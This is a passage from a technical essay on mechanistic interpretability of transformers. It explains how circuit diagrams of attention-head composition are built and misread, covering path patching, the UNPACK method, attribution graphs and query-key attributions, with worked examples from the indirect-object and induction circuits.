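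Head 8.3 probably has a different function. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it puts about 35% of its attention on "book", but about 5% if the verb does not suit the noun. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it directs 9.9 towards words that would fit. When they added a large multiple of 8.3.0's output direction to the stream, 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 had attended to rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent. The connection may be real, but its function is uncertain.

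A strong connection in the weights can have little effect for several reasons. The composition score is computed without attention patterns, so it can be high even if the later head never reads from the positions where the earlier head writes. The input may also contain little of what a component responds to. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) gives three conditions for a head to move information between two tokens: the tokens must together match a pair of directions in its QK matrix, the source token must also match a direction in its OV matrix, and the singular values involved must all be large enough.

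The inputs can have a substantial effect. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) splits attention scores in GPT-2 small into the contributions of the 64 QK components. When a head attends strongly to a token, a few components supply nearly the whole score, and these are largely the same across prompts. When the head does not attend, the components involved are completely different. The QK matrix has many sizeable singular values, so the weights alone do not show which few components will matter. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) reports that in five models of up to 7 billion parameters, a few components likewise capture the scores produced on real text far better than they capture the weights.

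Adding the same amount to the attention score of every source position doesn't change the attention pattern, however large the amount, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So an earlier head that writes the same vector at every position can't affect a later head's attention pattern through the keys, even if that vector closely matches what the later head reads.

### Adding a single run of the model

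*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) allows for such cases by combining the weights with one ordinary run of the model. Its method, UNPACK, holds every attention weight and MLP activation at its value from that run. It treats the remaining operations as linear, with the scale in layer normalisation held constant, so the model becomes a graph whose connections can be added up. UNPACK needs neither gradients nor a counterfactual prompt.

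UNPACK measures how strongly a component feeds a head's keys by taking the standard deviation, across source positions, of the component's contribution to the attention score. A component that adds 5 at each of three positions has a strength of 0, while one that adds 0, 0 and 8 has a strength of 3.8.

Chen and colleagues tested this measure on five Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They subtracted one component's output from what all later heads read and recorded how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Among components of the same layer, the rank correlation between a component's total strength and this drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86. This validates the measure for a component's summed influence on all later heads, but not for the strength of any single arrow.

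To trace routes, UNPACK works backwards from the output in three steps.

1. Give each component credit for its direct contribution to the logit difference.
2. Divide a head's credit among source positions, according to how much each contributed to the head's output.
3. Split each position's credit equally between the key, query and value, and divide each third among the earlier components that supplied that input. Then repeat from step 2 for each of those components.

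UNPACK treats MLPs similarly, with neurons in place of source positions. It can rank the senders into a head's queries, but because the equal split in step 3 is a convention, it cannot show whether the queries matter more than the keys.

One can also start from a head instead of the output. Chen and colleagues did this for the IOI circuit on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads by credit. The table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head of each kind, first without layer 0 heads and then with them.

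| Receiver input | Senders found by path patching | Rank without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| name movers' queries | S-inhibition heads | 1 | 3 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | duplicate-token heads | 1 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | induction heads | 2 | 5 |
| induction heads' keys | previous-token heads | 3 | 7 |

Without layer 0, the expected senders appeared in at least 95% of the traces. The method also distinguishes between a head's inputs, ranking the S-inhibition heads 1st for the name movers' queries but 10th for their keys. The agreement is impressive for a method that never patches anything, though it required only one head of each kind to rank highly.

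Heads in layer 0 take up many of the top places in the rankings because they receive a lot of credit on any prompt. Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term, a constant that the model adds to every input. To separate constant contributors from those specific to the task, they repeated the traces on ABC prompts, where no name is repeated. Head 3.0's share of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, and induction head 5.5's fell from 3.0% to 0.3%, while the layer-0 heads kept most of their share.

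But one of those layer-0 heads is 0.1, a duplicate-token head that was shown by path patching to act through the S-inhibition heads' values. Its share was 10.8% on IOI prompts and 14.7% on ABC prompts, so it would count as background under this test. Probably 0.1 always writes a good deal, and a repeated name changes what it writes rather than how much. Patching detects that change in content, but credit doesn't because it measures only the amount.

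The two methods also disagree in the other direction. Duplicate-token heads ranked first for the induction heads' queries and appeared in every trace, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they patched paths into those queries. The ABC comparison does not suggest that this contribution is constant, since head 3.0's share of the credit into the induction heads fell from 5.6% to 0.5%. Perhaps head 3.0 changes these queries in a way that doesn't affect the answer.

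Chen and colleagues stress that a large contribution need not be causally necessary, and they present UNPACK as a complement to patching. They also note that the comparison with ABC prompts is not always possible. For the task of completing a year, they had no matching prompt without the task, so they could only remove layer 0 from the rankings. The six heads that path patching had linked to the layer 8 MLP then ranked between 2nd and 31st among 60 components.

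## Drawing the diagram, and what each way of drawing leaves out

Path patching, gradients and weight comparisons all produce a list of senders, receiver inputs and scores. No readable drawing shows the whole list, and different layouts omit different parts.

### Three drawings of the induction circuit

The induction circuit has two heads and works on text of the form A B ... A, so it is small enough to draw in full. One layout gives every token its own residual stream and places each head across the streams it connects. Here it is as a grid, with the earlier head on top:

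| | first A | B | second A |
|---|---|---|---|
| previous-token head | key and value | query and output | |
| induction head | | key and value | query and output |

The grid shows how information moves from one token to another, but it has no line for composition. The reader has to infer composition from the column for B, where one head writes and a later head reads. The grid also doesn't show whether the induction head uses the copied A in its key or in its value.

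A second layout orders the heads by layer and labels each arrow with the input it enters:

previous-token head —K→ induction head

This drawing makes the composition explicit but leaves out the tokens, so it doesn't show that the earlier head's output matters at B and not elsewhere. Chen and colleagues keep both kinds of information by writing out one route at a time, with a component, a position and an input at each step. One of their IOI routes starts at the embedding of S2, passes through the first MLP at S2 and enters the value of head 8.6 at END. This works well for a few routes, but a circuit with many routes becomes a long list.

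Separating the inputs can also show that a mechanism is impossible. *Induction heads—illustrated* discusses a model that adds position vectors to the inputs of the queries and keys but not to those of the values. The diagram makes it clear that no head can then copy a position vector to another token, which the Q-composition version of induction requires. (A model might still work out positions in some other way.)

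The third layout is a table of senders and receiver inputs. For the induction heads in the IOI circuit, the results of Wang and colleagues give:

| Sender | Induction heads' queries | Induction heads' keys | Induction heads' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | no significant effect | the two main effects | no test reported |
| duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 | no significant effect | not among the main effects | no test reported |

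A table is harder to take in than a picture, but it can show which connections failed a test and which ones nobody tested. The other two layouts leave out the arrow in both cases.

Chen and colleagues present their IOI results in this form, with median ranks that exclude layer 0. The percentages show how often a sender of that kind appeared in the traces at all, and a dash marks a cell they leave empty.

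| Receiver input | S-inhibition | Induction | Duplicate-token | Previous-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name movers' keys | 10 (48%) | 14 (27%) | 13 (19%) | 14 (46%) |
| name movers' queries | 1 (100%) | 4 (63%) | 18 (5%) | 10 (56%) |
| S-inhibition heads' values | — | 2 (96%) | 1 (95%) | 10 (21%) |
| induction heads' keys | — | 21 (3%) | 8 (10%) | 3 (98%) |

Besides the four expected connections, a reader can see the weaker candidates that a picture would omit.

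### The legend of the indirect object figure

The well-known figure of the IOI circuit in Wang and colleagues' paper uses the layout with one stream per token. Its caption explains that a head's query and output arrows show which stream the head writes to, while its key/value arrows show which stream it reads from. So the lines join heads to streams and never join one head to another. (The paper's opening figure follows a different convention, with attention layers as nodes and interactions between layers as edges.)

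Two heads in different layers therefore look as though they compose if they use the same stream. At S2, the duplicate-token heads write to the stream and the induction heads form their queries from it. Path patching found no significant effect there, although the drawing suggests Q-composition. At END, the S-inhibition heads write to the stream, and both the name movers and the negative name movers form their queries from it. Path patching supports the connection to the name movers. Wang and colleagues don't describe searching for heads that affect the negative name movers' queries, so the figure gives no evidence for or against that connection.

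The legend also uses one line for keys and values, which the experiments separated. The fuzzy heads act through the S-inhibition heads' keys, while induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 act through those heads' values, but the diagram shows both effects on the same line. Readers can easily overlook queries because the caption describes the query line as a place where the head writes, although the head also reads its query from that stream.

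One can keep the streams and avoid these misreadings by adding a separate arrow, labelled Q, K or V, for each connection that passed a test. The stream lines show where a head acts, and the added arrows show what it was found to influence.

### Boxes, line widths and signs

Wang and colleagues sort the 26 heads into seven classes, which makes the figure readable, but an arrow between two boxes does not show which heads in them are connected. Heads in the same class can also behave differently. Of the eight backup name movers, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John" and writes towards "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

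The name on a box describes what its heads do on one task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, that earlier work had described as measuring the length of a line of text. They found that, on a wider range of text, the head also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 to each other, and does the same for the pieces of long words. The label "line-length head" would be correct in a diagram of the line-length task but misleading in a general map of the model.

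Line width needs a stated unit, because a composition score, a gradient estimate and a change in logit difference measure different things. The scale also matters, because strengths can vary widely. In Pythia-6.9B, Chen and colleagues' strengths for whole components spanned four to five orders of magnitude. On a linear scale, if the strongest connection were drawn 10 millimetres wide, one a thousand times weaker would be 0.01 millimetres wide, too thin to print. A logarithmic scale keeps weak connections visible but makes them look closer in strength to strong ones.

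Colour often shows the sign of an effect, which commonly causes confusion in two ways. First, sign conventions differ between methods. A helpful connection has a negative patching effect, whereas Chen and colleagues' method gives positive credit to a component that supports the answer. Second, an effect on the receiver can have the opposite sign to the effect on the answer. The S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", which helps the model answer "Mary". A diagram has to specify which effect the colour represents.

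### Cutoffs

Some diagrams keep every connection that scores above a fixed cutoff. Wang and colleagues included a backup name mover if its effect on the logit difference was above 2%, and they describe their choice of these heads as arbitrary. Chen and colleagues' table shows how much the cutoff can change a diagram. Drawing an arrow for every cell found in at least 95% of traces gives the four expected connections. Lowering the cutoff to 50% adds arrows from the induction and previous-token heads to the name movers' queries. Lowering it to 45% also adds arrows from the S-inhibition and previous-token heads to the name movers' keys.

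Other diagrams use a cumulative cutoff, keeping the connections with the highest absolute scores until these make up a chosen share of the total. The number of arrows depends heavily on how the scores are distributed. If each score is half the one before, three connections reach 80% of the total and four reach 90%. If each score is instead 98% of the one before, it takes 80 connections to reach 80% and 114 to reach 90%, so raising the cutoff adds 34 arrows instead of one.

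A cumulative score of 90% means that the chosen connections account for 90% of the total attribution score. That can differ from the share of the model's performance they preserve, because attribution scores may be inaccurate and may count helpful and harmful connections together. Measuring the preserved performance requires running the model with only the chosen connections intact.

### The same cutoff in a model with sparse attention

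Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, show how much the number of lines also depends on the model. They trained GPT-2 further so that most tokens ignore most other tokens. Each pair of positions in a head gets a gate, which is either 0 or 1, and the model multiplies the ordinary attention weight by it:

attention weight = gate × softmax weight

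Each gate opens at random, with a probability that depends on the query and the key. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss on ordinary text close to its original value. For GPT-2, the original loss was 3.48 and the target was 3.50. Afterward, only 0.22% of the token-to-token connections remained active.

Draye and colleagues then drew the attention edges needed to reach a cumulative attribution score of 0.9 on the IOI task, for both the original and the sparse model. The sparse model's diagram is far simpler. In most of this study, an "edge" is one token attending to another within a head, so the number of edges can't be read directly as the number of arrows between heads.

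Draye and colleagues also kept only the highest-ranked components and measured the logit difference. To preserve 90% of it on a letter-copying task, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across the IOI task and three others, in GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Sparse attention therefore simplifies a diagram with a line per pair of tokens more than it simplifies one with a node per head. The reported circuit sizes are on the low side, because for each model they used whichever of zero and mean ablation gave the smaller circuit.

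The clean diagram describes the sparse model, which does some of its computation differently from the original, as Draye and colleagues intended. On the IOI and year-completion tasks, only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. At the level of token pairs, the overlap between matching heads was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The diagram is useful to someone who can use the sparse model in place of the original, but it is weak evidence about GPT-2 as OpenAI released it.

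### Feature graphs that freeze attention

Many recent diagrams use features instead of heads as nodes. *Circuit Tracing*, from a group at Anthropic, introduced a common form, the attribution graph. The method replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP using a small number of active features. Each arrow shows how strongly one feature influences another during a single prompt.

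The method freezes the attention patterns at their values on that prompt so that the influences add up. Later papers do the same. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also freezes the scale in layer normalisation and adds an error term for what the transcoder does not reproduce. The resulting model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to a model that handles both images and text, and removes edges with negligible attribution before experts study the graph.

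Freezing attention leaves out the most important arrow in an induction circuit, the one into the induction head's key. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". That edge is correct, since some heads did copy the name, but it does not explain why they attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

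Each edge also combines all the heads that carry one feature's influence to another. These may be several heads in parallel, chains of heads, or both, and the graph shows only the sum of their effects.

### Query-key attributions

Kamath and colleagues recover the missing explanation by expanding the attention score, as one can for whole heads, but with features as the parts. They train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The stream at the query position q becomes

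x_q = Σ_i a_i(q) v_i + b + r(q)

where v_i is the direction of feature i, a_i(q) is how active it is at q, b is a constant bias and r(q) is the error left over. The same expansion applies at the key position k. Multiplying out the score gives

score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i(q) a_j(k) · v_iᵀ W_QK v_j + terms with b or r

Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the query position with a feature at the key position. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones. The terms with r show how much of the score comes from parts of the stream that the features do not capture.

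The diagram should join each query feature to the key feature it interacts with. For a similar sentence about "Aunt Mary Sue", they found that a "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Separately, a feature for names of aunts and uncles in the query interacts with the same kind of feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with names of aunts and uncles, are not strong. Two unpaired arrows into the query and two into the key would suggest all four combinations.

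### Head loadings and edges of one attention step

To know which heads need explaining, one has to know which heads carry an edge. Kamath and colleagues compute a head loading for each. If feature s is active at position p_s and feature t at a later position p_t, one layer further on, then

loading of head h = a_s a_t · P(h) · v_tᵀ W_OV(h) v_s

Here a_s and a_t are the two activations, and P(h) is head h's attention weight from p_t to p_s. The last factor measures how well the OV matrix turns the source feature into the target feature. With both activations at 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV factor of 0.1 has a loading of 0.09. Another head with an attention weight of 0.2 and an OV factor of 1 has a loading of 0.2, so it contributes more to the edge despite its lower attention weight.

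The formula works only if the edge crosses a single attention layer. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route can pass through any one of the heads or skip the layer, which gives 13 options per layer and 2,197 routes through three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by placing SAE features on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can still include several heads from one layer, but not a chain of heads across layers. Each edge has three parts, from attention, the MLP and the residual stream's direct connection.

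The effect of one feature on another through an MLP is linear with transcoders but not with SAEs on the residual stream, so attributions made with those SAEs may hold only for the prompt in question. Kamath and colleagues also considered transcoders that imitate attention layers, and SAEs on the attention layers' outputs. Both accumulated errors from layer to layer, until the error terms dominated the graph.

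Draye and colleagues divide an edge among heads without restricting its length. They compute the full influence of one feature on another, compute it again with one head's contribution blocked, and take the difference as that head's share. A chain through two heads counts towards both, so the shares can add up to more than the whole edge. Computing these shares took several hours per graph in the original GPT-2, but only a few minutes in the sparse model, because most of its attention weights are exactly zero. For the sentence "The opposite of 'large' is", it took five heads to account for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original.

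### What the interventions found

For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues traced both steps of the induction circuit. In the first step, heads copy "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". Their attention scores come mostly from features for first names in the query and for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. In the second step, heads at the later "Aunt" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Both steps therefore depend partly on meaning, whereas the textbook circuit matches identical tokens.

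To test the second step, they chose the heads with the highest loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where it entered these heads' attention scores. The values didn't change, so the same content was still available to copy. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted other typical names for aunts, which is good evidence that the feature helps direct attention. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads, probably because the other heads could no longer compensate.

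The question in their multiple-choice example is when the Second World War ended, and the options are 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C). An ordinary attribution graph shows the letter B feeding the answer "B", but again not why the model chose it. With query-key attributions, the main contribution in the key comes from a "correct answer" feature on option B. The heads involved tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature on B, and in further experiments also added it to A or C. They report that these edits changed the model's answer, and they regard this as confirming the mechanism. They could only partly trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

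Head loadings were most useful in a question about whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes" if the question says "yellow" and "No" if it says "red". In both cases, the graph has strong edges from fairly similar features on "banana", which do not explain the different answers. The loadings showed that different heads carry the edges, which a feature graph that adds up all the heads would not show. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

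### Limits, and extensions in 2026

Query-key attributions explain individual attention scores but not how the softmax weighs them against each other. A head may attend to "Sally" because "Sally" scores high or because every alternative scores low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including negative terms, but had no automatic way to find the important alternatives. They also did not examine the role of position in the induction example. With two aunts in the text, the model would presumably need positional information to choose the more recent one. In models with rotary embeddings, position also affects the score without being part of the residual stream.

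Luger and colleagues use the same attributions to draw single heads, such as one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". In their diagram, a feature for the sound at the end of the line enters the query, and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound enters the key. The value contains a feature for the line break itself, which the head turns into a feature that predicts another line break. The diagram shows that rhyme determines where the head attends but not what it copies.

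Another of their cases shows that a drawing by token position can miss why a head attends to a token. A head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a sentence about laughing. The tokens have no obvious connection, but the text was about a trip to Zambia, and the key at "a" contained a Zambian feature. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a", so this is K-composition. The later head tends to link a country with places that do not belong to it. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This replacement tests the match between query and key. The arrow from the earlier head is inferred from the overlap between the features it writes and those the later head reads, not from a patching experiment.

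Other work changes what the nodes represent. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed for Qwen3-1.7B, with circles for transcoder features and triangles for units that represent attention. These units come from a trained replacement for the attention layers. As Luger and colleagues note, the replacement learns its own query-key computation, so a triangle may not correspond to a head in the original model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among features and reports how much of each score remains unexplained. The unexplained part is worth including in the diagram, because without it a few labelled arrows can look like a complete explanation.

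### What the caption should state

Most of the misreadings above are avoidable if the caption describes the experiments behind the arrows. For the IOI diagram, the entries would be:

| Item | Entry for the IOI diagram |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 15 templates, each with both name orders; counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names |
| Ablation | when testing an arrow, the sender's output on the counterfactual prompt; when testing the whole circuit, averages over such prompts |
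| Threshold | 2% for backup name movers; no numerical cutoff given for the other classes |
| Inputs tested | name movers' queries; S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values; induction heads' queries and keys |
| MLPs | active and recomputed in every test, but not drawn, so an arrow may pass through them |
| Measured by path patching | arrows into the logits, the name movers' queries, the S-inhibition heads' keys and values, and the induction heads' keys |
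| Inferred | that name movers copy names through their values, from attention patterns and the copying test |

A caption for an attribution graph should also state which prompt the graph describes, whether the attention patterns were frozen, and how much of the influence comes from error terms. Draye and colleagues kept the features that account for 80% of the contribution to the output and the edges that account for 95% of the total effect. Other percentages could produce more or fewer arrows for the same sentence.

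Line style can show the type of evidence. Solid arrows can mark connections measured by patching, and dashed arrows those inferred from weights, attention patterns or gradient estimates. If tests found no sender for an input, a short crossed line can distinguish it from an input nobody examined.

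## Arrows that suggest composition the patching does not show

An arrow can mislead even when patching supports it, because readers tend to infer more from it than the patching test measured. The common misreadings have different causes, and an experiment that takes fairly little compute reveals most of them.

### Heads that act through an MLP

When Wang and colleagues tested a connection between two heads, they held the other heads fixed but let the MLPs recompute. The arrow from 7.3 to the query of 9.9 therefore covers four routes: a direct one, one through the MLP of layer 7, one through the MLP of layer 8, and one through both. Each further MLP doubles the number. Eight MLPs lie between duplicate-token head 0.1 and S-inhibition head 8.6, so the arrow between those heads covers 256 routes, only one of which is direct.

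The paper's MLP knockouts are a reason to take this seriously, since GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name when it loses either its first MLP or all of the other eleven. Wang and colleagues also used path patching to measure each MLP's direct effect on the logits. But neither experiment shows which arrows between heads depend on an MLP, because a knockout removes everything the MLP does, including work unrelated to the heads an arrow connects, and the direct-effect test measures only what the MLP sends straight to the output.

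To test whether an arrow is direct, one can repeat the path patching with the MLPs frozen too, so that only the sender's change reaches the receiver. The arrow is direct if the effect remains, but the diagram needs an MLP between the two heads if the effect disappears. If the effect shrinks, the reduction only roughly measures the effect through the MLPs, because softmax and layer normalisation are nonlinear.

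Leaving the MLPs free is defensible because an MLP cannot move information between token positions. An arrow that hides MLPs therefore still shows correctly which position the information left and where it arrived. But an MLP may have changed the information on the way, so the second head may not read what the first one wrote.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) avoids the ambiguity by making MLPs explicit nodes on every path. To test whether attention in layer 10 acts through the MLP of the same layer, for instance, one patches two paths together:

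attention 10 → MLP 10 → logits

attention 10 → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → logits

The replacement prompts have a starting year that ends in 01, so a component that normally favours years after the given one favours any year after 01, which produces larger errors.

The ambiguity is worse in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which scores direct and indirect effects together and selects nodes, not edges. An arrow between two selected heads could stand for an influence that passes through other heads as well as MLPs.

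### One arrow for a whole class

If a diagram groups the IOI heads by class, a single arrow from the four S-inhibition heads to the three name movers stands for twelve pairs of heads. Wang and colleagues tested each S-inhibition head's effect on the queries of all three name movers at once, which gives four measurements. These could be the same whether each S-inhibition head affects every name mover or only one.

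Some evidence suggests that the pairs differ. When Merullo and colleagues removed the highest-scoring component of each S-inhibition head in turn, the attention of name mover 9.9 changed noticeably for three of the heads but hardly at all for head 7.3.

Testing receivers together can reveal connections that separate tests miss. Wang and colleagues note that later name movers depend on earlier ones, and 10.0 reads the stream after 9.6 and 9.9 have written to it. If only 9.9's query changes, 10.0 may compensate and hide a real connection, so it makes sense to run both tests. Measuring all twelve sender-receiver pairs takes 18 passes per pair of prompts: two to record the outputs, one per sender to save the three altered queries, and twelve to measure the effects.

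Further back in the circuit, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, did examine individual pairs. They replaced heads' outputs with those from ABC prompts, singly and two at a time, on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Taking the effect to be the resulting fall in logit difference, they calculated

interaction(A, B) = effect of both − effect of A − effect of B

They did this for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. Every interaction was negative, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Removing either head in a pair therefore hurts performance less when the other is already gone, as one would expect if the S-inhibition heads depend on information from the earlier heads.

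The sizes ranged from −0.004 to −0.503, however, so drawing one line per class would hide differences of more than a hundredfold. Eight of the 36 pairs involve a previous-token head, and in the published circuit these heads affect the S-inhibition heads only through the induction heads. A negative interaction is therefore evidence of dependence, but not of a direct connection.

The same method gives some evidence that the S-inhibition heads influence the negative name movers, a connection that Wang and colleagues did not report testing. Without head 8.6, the harm from negative name mover 10.7 fell from 1.25 to 0.62, and the harm from 11.10 fell from 0.83 to 0.41. Path patching into the negative name movers' queries would show whether the influence is direct.

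### Two arrows in a row do not make a chain

Suppose head B writes two signals, p and t, to separate directions of the residual stream. Head A determines p, while t comes from the token embedding. Head C reads only t. Patching A changes B's output, and patching B's output changes C, but patching A has no effect on C through B. Each arrow in the diagram A → B → C is therefore correct, but the chain wrongly implies that A affects C through B.

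Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers should expect this in neural networks. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it.

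Mueller uses conditions from Joseph Halpern to say when a chain holds. Roughly, changing A must switch B between two values, and the two resulting situations must have different outcomes. The hiker example fails this test because the hiker survives in both situations. A chain also holds if A can put B into any of its possible states and every route from A to C goes through B. In a transformer, the residual stream carries A's output past B to all later components, so a single head is rarely the only route. Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow as a purely local claim, unless the middle component is a bottleneck or the earlier one can fully determine it.

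These examples are all-or-nothing, but Mueller argues that the same problem arises with the graded effects found in networks. A can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect the answer, while A hardly affects the answer at all. Researchers also apply cutoffs, which turn graded effects into arrows that are either present or absent.

The IOI search is partly protected against false chains because Wang and colleagues looked for senders that changed the final answer, not just the receiver. In the example with p and t, the arrow from A to B would appear only if p reached the answer by some route other than C. But this criterion can also leave out what feeds into a receiver. Mueller describes a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, in which a feature for counting upwards had no arrows into it. When he repeated the search with that feature's activation as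 the target instead of the model's prediction, he found features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The new graph also included features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the prompts more than how the model counts. Mueller suggests keeping some of these local arrows and using more varied prompts to filter out the incidental ones.

### The position signal

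The S-inhibition heads are a real example of a head B with two signals. Their output carries the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and either can keep the name movers from attending to "John". Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in these heads' outputs from six sets of prompts. The table gives the logit difference for each set.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
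|---|---|---|
| original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals nearly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is 1 for original and −1 for reversed, and name is 1 for original, 0 for random and −1 for reversed. The average error is about 7% of the original logit difference.

In a similar experiment on the duplicate-token and induction heads, one step earlier, changing the positions produced at least 88% of the drop seen with the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but keeping the positions produced less than 8%.

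So these earlier heads supply the position but hardly any of the name. The S-inhibition heads attend to S2, where "John" is already in the stream, so they could pick up the name without help from either group. The experiment is good evidence that the name "John" does not travel along the arrows from a duplicate-token head to an S-inhibition head and on to a name mover, though a reader who follows those arrows might conclude that it does.

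The position signal appears to be relative. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2, the logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before. They did not work out how the earlier heads encode this distance.

Both experiments replaced the heads' entire outputs, so by themselves they do not show which route the position signal took. Given the path patching results, it probably went through the S-inhibition heads' values, but confirming this would require a test that follows one change along the whole chain.

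### One edge belongs to many paths

Patching a single edge does not provide such a test. Changing what head 5.5 passes to head 8.6 changes the output of 8.6, which can affect every later component. The result therefore reflects all the paths that use this edge. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of the 12 heads in a layer or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives 26 options per layer. Counting only components, and ignoring token positions and the choice of query, key or value, 26⁵ partial paths lead from the embedding to 5.5 and 2 × 26³ lead from 8.6 to the logits. About 418 billion complete paths share this edge.

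Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' expansion makes it possible to patch any one of these paths separately, and *Observable Propagation* (2023) adapted path patching to score single paths. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), added an automatic search. For a path a → b → c → logits, let x be a component's normal input and f the function it computes, and let x_a′ be the input to a on the counterfactual prompt. The method passes along only the change that this path causes:

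Δ_a = f_a(x_a′) − f_a(x_a)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

It then adds Δ_c to the final stream and computes the logits, leaving everything else unchanged. In the example with p and t, the change in A alters p, so B passes on only a change in p. That change doesn't affect C, so the path correctly scores zero.

Testing every path is impossible, so the search works backwards from the logits and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. The assumption can fail if two paths with opposite effects share their final steps, because the effects cancel in the partial path's score and the search may drop both.

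On IOI in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the published circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. These figures don't penalize extra components, so lowering the threshold can only raise them. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method did about as well as exact edge patching in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.24 against 2.30 and the same CMD of 0.02. It did badly on IOI in Qwen-2.5, with a CPR of 0.35 against 0.28 for random scores. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges for a model with more layers. The benchmark evaluates edges, so they had to score each edge by summing the scores of the paths through it. These results therefore don't show directly whether the paths are right.

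Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024; not the Chen behind UNPACK), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, wanted to avoid the problems that Mueller describes. They split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts, separating each head's effect alone from its effect through the layer's MLP. For each text, they removed connections as long as the model's top prediction stayed the same. They then looked for paths that survived on texts requiring a skill, such as induction, but not on altered texts that did not require it.

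Chen, Zhu and colleagues found 466 paths for induction. Removing them left the model with none of its original predictions on induction texts, while removing 500 random paths left 29%. The selected paths clearly matter more than random ones, but it is less clear that they are specific to induction. Removing the 325 paths for the previous-token skill left only 8% of predictions on the induction texts, and removing the induction paths left none on texts that tested the previous-token skill. The researchers expect some overlap because they think complex skills build on simpler ones.

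Even when researchers measure complete paths, a diagram may obscure which paths they measured. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) extends paths one step at a time, keeping the best ones, then merges them into a graph. Each edge's score is a sum over the paths that begin with that edge. Two paths that cross at a node can look like four, because a reader can follow either path into the node and either path out. If the argument depends on one path, drawing that path separately is safer.

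### Queries and keys multiply

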